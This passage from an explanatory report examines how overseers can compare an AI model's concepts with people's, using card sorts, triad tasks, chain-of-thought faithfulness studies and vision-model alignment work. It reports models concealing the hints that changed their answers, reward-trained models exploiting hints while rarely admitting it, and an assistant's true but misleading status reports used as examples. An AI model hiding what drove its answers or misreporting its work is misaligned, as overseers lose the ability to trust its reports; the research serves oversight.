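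Card 4 suggests a narrower difference. The model put card 7 under "not deceptive" although the statement turned out to be false, so it isn't treating every false statement as deceptive. Its sort fits a rule that a statement is deceptive if the speaker knows it is false, while the people's sort fits a rule that it is deceptive if the speaker is trying to create a false belief. If the model screened another assistant's reports by the first rule, it would flag a knowingly false "I ran all the tests" but pass a true "Every test I ran passed", even if that was meant to mislead.

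The placement of a single card could also be a mistake. To check, the overseer can write more true but misleading statements on other subjects and see where the model puts them. The overseer can also have the model sort the original cards again by a different criterion, such as whether the programmer would be left with a false belief. If card 4 now joins cards 1 to 3, the model can identify the statement as misleading but doesn't classify that as deception, and a clearer instruction may be enough to correct the mismatch.

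### Can a model predict how people sort?

The published tests of language models on card sorts have a different purpose, which is to help designers learn whether a model can stand in for people, who are slow to recruit. In early 2024, Sauro, Schiavone and Lewis of MeasuringU gave ChatGPT-4 the names of 40 products from the website of Best Buy, an electronics retailer, and asked it to group them. Nielsen (2024), in *UX Roundup*, compares the result with sorts of the same products by 200 people. ChatGPT and the people both produced five groups. In three runs with slightly different prompts, ChatGPT put between 63% and 77% of the products in the group that matched the people's, averaging 68%.

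That percentage doesn't correct for chance agreement. In the eight-card example, the same measure would give 7 out of 8, or 88%, while the ARI is 0.49. Someone also has to decide which groups correspond. When MeasuringU compared themes that separate ChatGPT runs had found in user comments, one called "Navigation and Clutter" could have matched a broader theme about navigation or another about clutter. MeasuringU acknowledged in a follow-up that the products were an easy case because they were concrete and familiar.

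Nielsen objects that ChatGPT got only the product names and would probably have done better with the full descriptions from the website. This is a fair point about prediction, but if the aim is to compare concepts, giving the model more information than the people had would make any difference between the sorts harder to interpret.

*Card Sorting Simulator* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2025) reports a much larger test. It used 28 open sorts that practitioners had run for their own projects, in fields such as healthcare, finance and transport, with 1,399 participants in total. The median study had 34 cards and 34 participants. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, in the versions available in February 2025.

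They wrote four prompts. The first told the model to imagine that it was all the participants in a study and to produce a separate sort for each. The second asked for the similarity matrix that these participants would produce, and the third for the single grouping that best summed up their sorts. The fourth was the same as the third but left out the background, such as the participants' instructions and demographics. Only GPT-4o could produce usable output for the first two. Its average scores against the human clusters were:

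| What GPT-4o produced | NMI | ARI | Changes needed to match people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sort for each simulated person | 0.50 | 0.10 | 19.0 |
| A similarity matrix | 0.68 | 0.39 | 12.0 |
| One overall grouping | 0.68 | 0.42 | 11.3 |
| One overall grouping, no background | 0.69 | 0.42 | 11.9 |

NMI is normalised mutual information, the study's main measure. The median study had 34 cards, so 11 or 12 changes mean that about a third of the cards were in the wrong place, which is not obvious from a score of 0.68.

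### Why mutual information flatters a weak match

Mutual information measures how much one learns about a card's group in one sort by finding out its group in the other. Normalising it puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(P;M)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[H(P)+H(M)]}.$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy of the people's sort, which measures the uncertainty about which group a randomly drawn card belongs to, and $H(M)$ is the same for the model's sort. The mutual information $I(P;M)$ is how much knowing a card's group in one sort reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other. In the eight-card example, the entropies are 1 and 0.954 bits and the mutual information is 0.549 bits, so the NMI is 0.56.

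Now suppose the model had put each of the eight cards in its own group. We would learn nothing about deception from this sort, since no two statements are grouped together. But knowing a card's group would identify the card, and therefore also the group people put it in. The mutual information is thus 1 bit, and the entropies are 1 bit for the people's sort and 3 bits for the model's. This gives an NMI of 0.50, while the ARI is 0.

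NMI also somewhat inflates the scores of ordinary sorts, especially when the groups are small. Two random sorts of 32 cards into eight groups of four have an average NMI of 0.43. The studies in the simulator test were typically about this size, with a median of eight human clusters. If we rescale NMI so that 0.43 becomes zero and a perfect score stays at 1, GPT-4o's 0.68 becomes about 0.44, and the 0.50 for simulated individuals becomes a little over 0.1. Both are close to the ARI. Kuric and colleagues used adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance, in their study of smaller card sets because NMI can be biased.

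That study also gives a rough benchmark for models. The similarity matrices of two random groups of about 13 people correlated at 0.91 for electrical goods and 0.68 for banking terms. In the simulator test, the matrices GPT-4o generated correlated with the human ones at 0.47. The cards were different, so the comparison is loose, but GPT-4o seems to have been further from people than two small groups of people are from each other.

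### Where the sorts differed

Some of the models' groups were too broad. In a study about finance, the model put a large share of the cards under "Financial operations", while the participants made several smaller groups of operations that they expected to find together. In another study, the model put commercial materials under "Sales & marketing", while the participants sorted them by subject.

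Other groups were too narrow. The model tended to put the few cards that shared a specific feature in their own group, even where participants had combined them with other cards based on a looser idea or a common use. Adepegba sees a similar difference in the Best Buy sorts, with people grouping products by how they use them and ChatGPT following standard retail categories. An overseer would struggle to spot this kind of mismatch from the group names, because "Financial operations" is a sensible name.

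The simulated individuals were the least realistic. In 5 of the 28 studies, GPT-4o gave every simulated participant the same sort, and in the others the sorts looked much like random noise. Real participants disagreed in more orderly ways, with the same minority groupings recurring across people. Asking GPT-4o for a single overall grouping therefore represents real participants better than averaging its simulated ones.

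The choice of model made little difference. With the third prompt, Claude had the highest ARI, 0.48, and DeepSeek the lowest, 0.41. The gap between these two was the only statistically significant difference between models on the NMI. The background information made no significant difference, even in the eight studies that specified whom they had recruited.

Agreement was lower for larger and more technical card sets. Average NMI was 0.77 for studies with up to 26 cards, 0.70 for those with 27 to 45, and 0.65 for those with more. It was 0.78 for simple labels and 0.64 for labels that required specialist knowledge. Some of the decline with size may come from the measure, because chance raises NMI less in larger sets if the number of groups stays the same. Two random sorts into eight equal groups have an average NMI of 0.43 with 32 cards but only 0.23 with 64. The effect of technical labels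 is easier to believe, although the technical sets may also have been larger.

The models also made clerical errors, most often leaving cards out, sometimes while stating that every card was there. When the researchers had a model repair its own answer, it might put the missing card in a new group by itself. In the finished sort, this would look like a judgment that the card resembles no other. The researchers found it more efficient to rerun the original prompt, which they did for about 17% of the prompts. Anyone looking for concept mismatches should count the cards before interpreting the groups.

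All three researchers belong to the research arm of UXtweak, which sells card-sorting software. UXtweak supplied the data and helped pay for the work, yet the paper declares no competing interests. The company could gain from a finding that models are useful in card sorting. It also sells access to human participants, so it could gain from the paper's conclusion that models should supplement people, not replace them. The cards and sorts are confidential, so outsiders can't check the scores or see which cards the models misplaced.

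### A prediction is not the model's own sort

The simulator prompts told the models to sort as a study's participants would, but an overseer looking for a concept mismatch wants to know how the model itself groups things. A model might correctly predict that people will call "Every test I ran passed" deceptive, yet not treat it as deceptive when it screens reports. Its predicted sort would then match the people's despite the mismatch. A low score could mean that the model has different concepts, or only that it is bad at predicting how people will sort.

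There are signs that the models weren't really imitating anyone. Telling them who the participants were did not make their groupings match people's any better, which would make sense if they produced much the same grouping for any audience. MeasuringU's follow-up gave ChatGPT-4 the menu of the US tax authority's website and told it to navigate like a real person. It found the right place for nine or ten of the ten questions in each run, while 33 people averaged about 51%. The simulated sorts may therefore be closer to the models' own groupings than intended, but the scores don't measure how close.

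The direct approach is to ask the model to sort the cards by its own criteria. In *Categorical Organization in Memory*, an informal example, ChatGPT organised 665 topic tags from a blog. The result is useful for oversight only if the overseers sort the same cards under the same instructions. They can then ask the model, in a second run, to predict their sort. If it misplaces card 4 in its own sort but not in the prediction, it can already apply the word as the overseers do, and an instruction to follow their usage might be enough. If it misplaces the card both times, it probably needs examples.

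Adepegba's February 2026 column still relies on the Best Buy test and the simulator study, whose models are now old. Current models probably leave out fewer cards, but that doesn't mean their groupings are closer to people's.

A single run isn't enough with any model. In the tax-menu test, moving one branch of the menu to the front raised ChatGPT-4's success on one question from one run in five to four in five, so it makes sense to shuffle the cards between runs. Adepegba suggests three or four runs with slightly different prompts and treats cards that change groups as ambiguous. Nielsen points out that it would be easy to do 200 runs and combine them. The formula for the human similarity matrix also works with runs in place of people, but the result shows how much one model's sorting varies between runs rather than how much people differ. If card 4 lands under "deceptive" in 100 of 200 runs,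 the model has no settled boundary there, and the overseer should expect its verdicts on such statements to vary.

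## Can a model's think-aloud be trusted to describe its categories?

If a model puts "Every test I ran passed" under "not deceptive", the overseer will naturally ask why. The model will give a reason, and it may also have written some reasoning before it placed the card. If either text described the model's category accurately, the overseer could learn the category's boundary from it instead of testing card by card. Psychologists faced the same problem with people, and found that the accuracy of people's accounts depends heavily on when they are asked and what they are asked for.

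### What people can report about their thinking

In a think-aloud, participants say what they are thinking while they do a task. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) used a simple model of memory to predict which reports to trust. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, and people can usually put these into words. A concurrent report, given during the task, comes straight from short-term memory. A retrospective report, given afterwards, can still be good if the task was short and the question follows at once. Otherwise participants must search long-term memory, and they may fill the gaps by inferring what they probably thought. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that, for decision making, concurrent reports contained more information than retrospective ones and gave more insight into the steps of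 a decision.

Thinking aloud mostly leaves the thinking unchanged. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people had to work out which feature of some letters, such as size or colour, determined the right answer. The 40 people who thought aloud did as well as the 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. (Later tests found exceptions, including changes in people's accuracy at simple addition.)

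Asking people for reasons changes the task. When people had to justify each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, they solved it in fewer moves and then did better on a harder version. Giving reasons made them work out things they would not otherwise have considered. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, therefore have participants first practise thinking aloud on multiplication problems such as 24 × 36. A good report is a series of fragments like "carry the 2", with no explanation for the listener.

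Some thoughts never reach speech. Recognising a familiar thing takes a fraction of a second and leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory. Practised skills leave few, and people under a heavy mental load tend to stop talking. Much everyday categorising is recognition, so a person who calls a robin a bird may have nothing to report except the answer. A participant's report is reasonable evidence of the thoughts it mentions, but a thought it omits may still have played a part.

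### When people give the wrong reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

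In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students who gave such an answer almost never mentioned the word pairs, although they remembered the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

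Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories of cause and effect that an outsider could apply just as well. They tested this with a passage from a novel. Readers of the full text wrongly reported that certain details had increased its emotional impact, and readers whose text lacked those details predicted almost exactly the same effect. On this view, people's explanations are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

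Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies asked participants for information that had never been in their memory. Some participants would have had to compare themselves with people in another experimental group. Others had to say how they would have reacted under different conditions, or answered long after the event. This seems a fair objection to drawing broad conclusions about verbal reports, but it doesn't make answers to "Why did you put this card here?" reliable, and that is the question an overseer most wants to ask. People are far more likely to answer it with a theory about their thinking than they are when asked "What are you thinking?"

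### Where the likeness to a model fails

Many language models write out reasoning, known as chain of thought, before they answer. This resembles a concurrent report, and an explanation that a model gives after its answer resembles a retrospective one. The later explanation has a weakness, because the model can write a plausible reason from the question and its answer alone.

A person who thinks aloud describes a process that would have happened anyway, but when a model writes a reasoning step, that text becomes input for everything it writes next, including its answer. Asking for reasoning can therefore change how a model sorts, and perhaps its triad choices too. However, the answer does not always depend on the content of the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. This changed the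 answer much more often on some tasks than on others. Where the answer stayed the same, the written steps probably had little effect on it.

Training also shapes the think-aloud text. Developers often reward reasoning models for correct final answers, which reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct answer, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached that answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic trained models in a setting where exploiting a hint earned reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

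### Do models mention what changed their answers?

The same work by Chen and colleagues provides the best-known test of whether stated reasons match actual causes. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. If the answer switched to the hinted one, the hint had presumably caused the change. The measure is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning admits using the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}.$$

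"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" measured how often models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so an overseer shouldn't treat length as a sign that the reasoning is honest.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. Models least often acknowledged appeals to consistency (35.5%) and the user's stated opinion (53.9%).

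Whether the overseer reads the reasoning or the final answer also matters. A keyword count found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it, but the answers may also omit it because they are short and leave most things out. Keyword counts can also overstate acknowledgement, because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so differences of a few points between models mean little. On hints about the user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

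The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on standard benchmarks, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and arguing for it differently each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not fully reliable. A model sensitive to the order of cards could give a sensible reason for every placement without ever mentioning the order, much like the people who chose the stockings on the right.

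Hint tests stop being useful once a model ignores the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem" and proposes a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model.

### Does an explanation help to predict the next answer?

Their idea is that an accurate explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. The researchers gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer about a second patient who differed in at most two features, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

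$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it adds 6 of the 20 points available, so NSG is 0.30. A negative score means the explanation made the predictions worse.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. The gains varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. An overseer who asks a model to explain its use of "harmful" should probably expect a gain closer to 6%.

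Some of the shortfall arises because models answer inconsistently, which makes them impossible to predict perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached 77.8%, while the model's explanations yielded 35.6%. Inconsistency thus accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

For each of the ten models the paper lists, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car go straight and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, killing the men again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. But misleading explanations do not seem to mainly conceal social biases.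 In predictions of people's income, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age did not.

Mayne and colleagues also tested something close to Nisbett and Wilson's claim about outsiders by replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gains fell in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so an outsider's explanation gave roughly 90% of the benefit. The remainder is evidence that a model's own explanations carry some information about it that an outsider's don't. But most of what makes a model's explanations useful seems to be available to any capable model given the question and the answer.

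Language models used as predictors can bypass the explanation, according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), so a correct prediction does not prove that the explanation supplied the information. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both people and models as predictors, before and after they saw explanations, and also found that explanations helped.

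### Can a model report its own internal states?

A more direct test of self-knowledge is to change a model's internal state and check whether it can report the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method called "concept injection". Researchers add a pattern representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's internal activity, then ask the model about its state. Because they put the concept there, they know the right answer. Models sometimes answered accurately. But the paper warns that models often make up claims about their own states, and that injection creates conditions unlike those in training or use.

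An accurate answer isn't enough to count as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) lists four conditions:

- the report describes the internal state correctly;
- changing the state would change the report;
- the model doesn't work out the state by reading its own earlier output;
- the report comes from a representation of the state, and isn't just the state spilling over into words.

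A model injected with the concept of bread might write two sentences about baking, then use them to identify the concept. A report produced this way would fail the third condition. *Latent Introspection* (2026) rules this out by injecting the concept only while the model processes the first part of a conversation and removing it before the question. The transcript is the same with or without the injection, so it contains no clue. Under some prompts, the model's answers still carried information about whether there had been an injection and which concept it was. Later processing may be picking up what the injection left behind, so the paper doesn't conclude that the model has a dedicated ability to monitor itself.

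These experiments test whether a model can detect that one concept is active at one moment, but a category's boundary is a pattern across many cases, most of which the model has never seen. A model could therefore pass every injection test and still misdescribe its category of deceptive statements.

### Defining a concept and applying it

People who state a sorting rule nearly always follow it, at least when the rule is simple. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell in which people said where a card belonged and then placed it. The participants contradicted themselves on 11 of 34,408 trials.

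Language models have done much worse. The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested misclassified examples, and they also failed 40% of the time on each of two other tasks, even for concepts they had defined correctly. One task was to produce an example under constraints, such as a game in which a given player has a dominant strategy. The other was to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, failing 23% of the time on the first task and 29% on the second, while Qwen2-VL failed 62% and 52% of the time.

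Because a definition alone may be too easy a test, the researchers also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept. Under this stricter test, the model's later answers were only modestly more reliable.

They also devised an automatic test. When a model answered a benchmark question correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers in separate queries. The grades were inconsistent with the model's own answers 31% of the time. The paper reports this as 0.62 because it doubles the figure so that 1 means chance. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, undoes the doubling and points out that reasoning models are more coherent. This is true of the simpler test, in which a model classifies an example it has just produced. o3-mini contradicted itself about 2% of the time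 in that test, but 33% of the time in the grading test.

Recent language models can still state a rule correctly and misapply it. *KLEAR* (2026) gave three Korean language models 287 questions designed to require the application of knowledge, then classified the 514 wrong answers by cause. In 288 of them (56%), the model had stated the right rule but misjudged its scope or conditions. This is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how often the models failed overall. It does suggest that a model that states a rule correctly is most likely to go wrong in judging where the rule applies.

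Models can also misjudge definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models detected terms used in the wrong context but overlooked gaps in definitions and rejected some correct ones. Asking a model to approve the overseer's definition of a word is therefore a weak check that the two agree on its meaning.

### Checking a stated rule against new cases

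A stated rule is most useful as a prediction. Wilson tested people's rules this way in a 1970s study that Ericsson and Simon describe. Participants learned a concept, wrote down their rule and sorted a set of test items. A week later, both they and strangers sorted the same items using the written rules. The participants' second sorts were closer to the strangers' sorts than to their own first ones, so they had known something the first time that they hadn't written down. Still, all the sorts were quite similar, and the written rules contained most of the information.

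*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) adapted the idea to models. It gave them short strings of words to classify by a hidden rule, such as whether the string ends in "capybara", and then asked them to state the rule. The researchers had written the rules and could mark the answers. For a word like "deceptive" there is no hidden rule to compare with, so the overseer has to compare the model's statement with what the model does next:

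1. Have the model classify a first set of cases without asking for reasons, which could change the result.
2. Ask for its rule with an open question. "Do you go by the speaker's intention?" suggests an answer.
3. Write new cases of several kinds, including some on which plausible rules disagree.
4. Have one person predict the model's answers from the rule alone, and another from the first set of classifications without the rule.
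5. Have the model classify each new case several times in fresh sessions, and take its most common answer.
6. Count the misses for each kind of case.

Suppose the model has sorted the eight statements about the website and put "Every test I ran passed" under "not deceptive". When asked for its rule, it answers that a statement is deceptive if the speaker means to create a false belief, which is also the overseers' rule. An overseer then writes 20 new statements. One of the misleading ones is "Nobody has complained since the update", which the assistant says while the site is still offline.

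| Kind of statement | Number | The rule predicts | Model calls deceptive | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright lie | 5 | deceptive | 5 | 0 |
| True but misleading | 5 | deceptive | 1 | 4 |
| Honest mistake | 5 | not deceptive | 0 | 0 |
| Frank admission | 5 | not deceptive | 0 | 0 |

The model's stated rule predicts 16 of its 20 answers, and all four misses are among the five misleading truths. If the model followed the rule but made random errors on 5% of cases, it would depart from the rule on four or more of those five only about three times in 100,000.

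The second person, who saw where the model put the original eight cards but not its rule, predicts 18 answers correctly. NSG is therefore (0.80 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = −1, so the model's explanation made its answers harder to predict. A narrower rule, that a statement is deceptive if the speaker knows it is false, predicts 19 correctly, which suggests that the model sorts by something closer to this rule than to the overseers' concept it stated.

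Misses can also arise because the rule is vague. To check, overseers can have two people apply it independently and see whether their predictions agree. If they do, the overseers can give the rule back to the model as an explicit instruction, with new statements. If the model still accepts statements that are true but misleading, it probably interprets the rule more narrowly than the overseers do.

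## Do vision models group images as people do?

An ordinary image classifier can't state a rule in words, so researchers infer its concepts from how it groups pictures. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes an example with photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour. A model could make this choice even if it named all three animals correctly.

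### Bigger networks did not agree more

By 2022, the best vision models outperformed people on ImageNet, a standard test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.099) between how well models did on this test and how much they agreed with people on the THINGS triads.

Larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Networks with different architectures (ways of connecting their parts) agreed with people about equally often if they had the same training objective (the score that training tries to improve). Changing the objective while keeping the architecture made a substantial difference. Models trained on captioned images, or on a larger and more varied collection than ImageNet, could match people better, most clearly after an adjustment called a linear transformation.

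A linear transformation stretches, shrinks and mixes the features in a network's embedding, but it can't add information that the network lacks. Take the earlier example of the robin, the penguin and the bat, in which the model gave more weight to "flies" and the person to "bird". Doubling the model's "bird" values and halving its "flies" values gives exactly the person's values. For the robin,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & \tfrac{1}{2}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

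The model would now pick the bat, as the person does.

For each real network, the researchers found the transformation that best fitted people's choices about some of the objects, then tested it on triads of other objects. Agreement rose substantially, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences in how much each feature counts. The best networks reached 60% to 61.5% agreement, against a noise ceiling of about 67%. These networks had trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images but scored about the same, so the researchers doubted that more data would close the gap.

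Agreement also varied by subject. The networks' activity captured the human dimensions well for food and animals but poorly for sports and royal objects. For vehicles, some ImageNet classifiers did best before the transformation, while models trained on captions were among the worst. An overseer who needs a model to group vehicles as people do would therefore choose poorly by relying on the overall ranking.

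### The same choices from different features

An agreement score doesn't show which features a network relies on. To find out, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, treated VGG-16 as another participant. VGG-16 is a classifier from 2014 that researchers often compare with the human brain. They showed it 13 photographs of each THINGS object and used its internal activity to compute its choices on 20 million random triads. They then fitted one embedding to these choices and another of the same kind to 4.7 million human choices. The network's embedding had 70 dimensions and the human one had 68. Because both described the same objects, the researchers could match each human dimension with the most similar one in the network.

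Two raters looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They judged whether the images shared a meaning, a look, both, or neither. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as "food-related", and only a few were mixed. The network had a much larger share of visual dimensions, such as "round" or "green", and of mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, although it was smaller in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

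The researchers checked two other explanations. The first was that the raters' labels were unreliable. Unreliable labels shouldn't match an independent measure, but an embedding made only from text predicted the dimensions labeled semantic better than the visual ones, and could separate the two kinds with up to 90% accuracy. The second was that people had judged the objects while the network had used the whole photograph. To test this, the researchers gave 300 triads to two new groups, telling one to attend to the object and the other to the whole image. The two groups agreed with each other about as well as people in the object group agreed among themselves.

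Many of the network's dimensions still looked familiar, including one that seemed to be about animals. The researchers tested whether such dimensions really tracked what their labels suggested:

- They made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that most affected a dimension.
- They had an image generator produce pictures that scored as high as possible on it.
- They edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black, and measured how the scores changed.

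The results largely fitted the labels, and on this evidence one would have concluded that the network had a dimension for animals.

In the direct comparison, however, some animals that scored high on the human dimension scored very low on the network's, while cages, mesh and natural objects that weren't animals scored high on the network's. A dimension for string-like things had a similar problem. Even the best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at only about 0.80, so one accounts for about 64% of the variation in the other. The two full similarity matrices correlated at 0.55. In the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, Mahner says that standard techniques would have missed the problem with the animal dimension.

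High-scoring pictures show what raises a dimension's value, but they can't reveal an animal that fails to raise it. If a conservation group used the "animal" dimension to decide which wildlife camera photographs a person should look at, that person would see empty cages and never see some of the animals. To trust the label, the group would need photographs with and without animals, chosen without the network's help, and would have to count both false alarms and missed animals.

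The differences also affected choices. For 10 million triads, the researchers removed one dimension at a time to find which removal most changed the probability of the choice. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, and visual and mixed ones for the network. In a sizable fraction of triads, people and the network made the same choice but relied on different dimensions. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, for example, a person might reject the cake because it isn't an animal, and a network might reject it because of its colours. If a woolly cushion with colours like the animals' replaced the cake, the person would still reject it, but the network might not.

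### Right about the label, wrong about the larger group

VGG-16 learned to tell 1,000 categories apart without any information about which ones belong together. Such training penalizes a classifier equally for mistaking a lizard for a fern or for a dog. One would therefore expect classifiers to handle the categories they were trained on much better than broader ones such as "animal".

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested this with a new set of judgments from 473 people, called Levels. It has three kinds of triad:

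- coarse, with three different categories, such as a lizard, a dog and a fern;
- fine, with three members of one category, such as three dogs;
- class boundary, with two members of one category and one of another.

Five people judged each triad. The table shows how often models chose the majority's answer, and how often one person matched the majority of the other four.

| | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
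|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, an ImageNet classifier | 35% | 41% | 94% |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 43% | 49% | 70% |
| SigLIP, trained to match images with text | 47% | 53% | 82% |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 57% | 58% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |
| One person | 62% | 66% | 89% |

ViT-L did better than a typical person at class boundaries but barely better than chance on coarse triads. The first result is unsurprising because Levels uses photographs from ImageNet, whose categories ViT-L had learned to label. The second fits the researchers' finding that a smaller classifier internally placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

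If training on narrow labels causes the problem, broader labels should help. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared networks trained to sort images into eight classes with networks trained on 1,000. The eight-class network matched human similarity judgments better for over 80% of concepts, and in every semantic category.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from networks trained on Ecoset, an image collection with 565 everyday categories. They report that these networks match people less well than ImageNet networks do, and suggest this is because ImageNet has more classes. But their results are more mixed than that. The Ecoset version did better on coarse triads in three of the four architectures they tried, and worse on class boundaries in three of the four. This pattern would make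 sense if networks learn large groups from broad labels and exact boundaries from narrow ones. Ecoset and ImageNet also contain different images, so the eight-class study is the better test of the effect of the number of classes.

### Teaching a network the human groups

According to Lampinen and Greff, THINGS has too few images to correct this by training networks directly on human triad choices, because a powerful model soon overfits them and loses much of what it had learned. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues therefore developed AligNet, a three-step method that uses the human choices to adjust one model and then uses that model to train the others.

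**Align a teacher.** The teacher is a large version of SigLIP. The researchers first estimated, for each THINGS triad, the probability $p^*$ that people would choose each of the three pairs as the most similar. They then looked for a linear transformation $W$, plus a constant shift, that would bring the teacher's probabilities $q$ close to these. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{triads}}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} p^*\log\frac{p^*}{q}\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert W-\bar{w}I\rVert^2 .$$

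The first part measures how far the teacher's probabilities are from people's. In the second, $\bar{w}I$ rescales all features by the same amount, so the penalty discourages large changes that would destroy the teacher's finer distinctions. This step raised the teacher's agreement on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

The researchers placed about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in the adjusted teacher's embedding and used k-means to divide them into clusters. They then generated 10 million triads, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher assigned a probability to each of the three pairs in a triad.

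They then distilled these probabilities into other networks, called students, by training them to reproduce the probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original settings. Suppose the teacher gives 0.8 to the fox and the cat, and 0.1 to each of the other pairs. A student that gives 0.7 to the fox and the starfish, 0.2 to the fox and the cat, and 0.1 to the cat and the starfish has a loss of 0.91. If it moves to 0.7 for the fox and the cat and 0.15 for each of the other pairs, its loss falls to 0.03. Training on probabilities also gives the student information about how uncertain each choice is, which training on the chosen pair alone would not.

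After this training, the students all agreed with people on 59% to 63% of THINGS triads, up from 35% to 51%. On Levels, they agreed on 66% to 69% of coarse triads, 59% to 63% of fine ones and 93% to 94% of those at class boundaries. On coarse triads, they predicted the majority's answer better than a typical individual, who matched it 62% of the time. The students' uncertainty also became more human. On coarse triads, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

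How much of this came from human judgments? The researchers also tried the linear transformation alone, and separately had the students learn from a teacher that had not been adjusted to match people. For coarse triads, the results were:

| | Unchanged | Transformation only | Unadjusted teacher | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 35% | 42% | 58% | 69% |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 47% | 68% | 52% | 68% |
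| DINOv2 | 57% | 66% | 49% | 69% |

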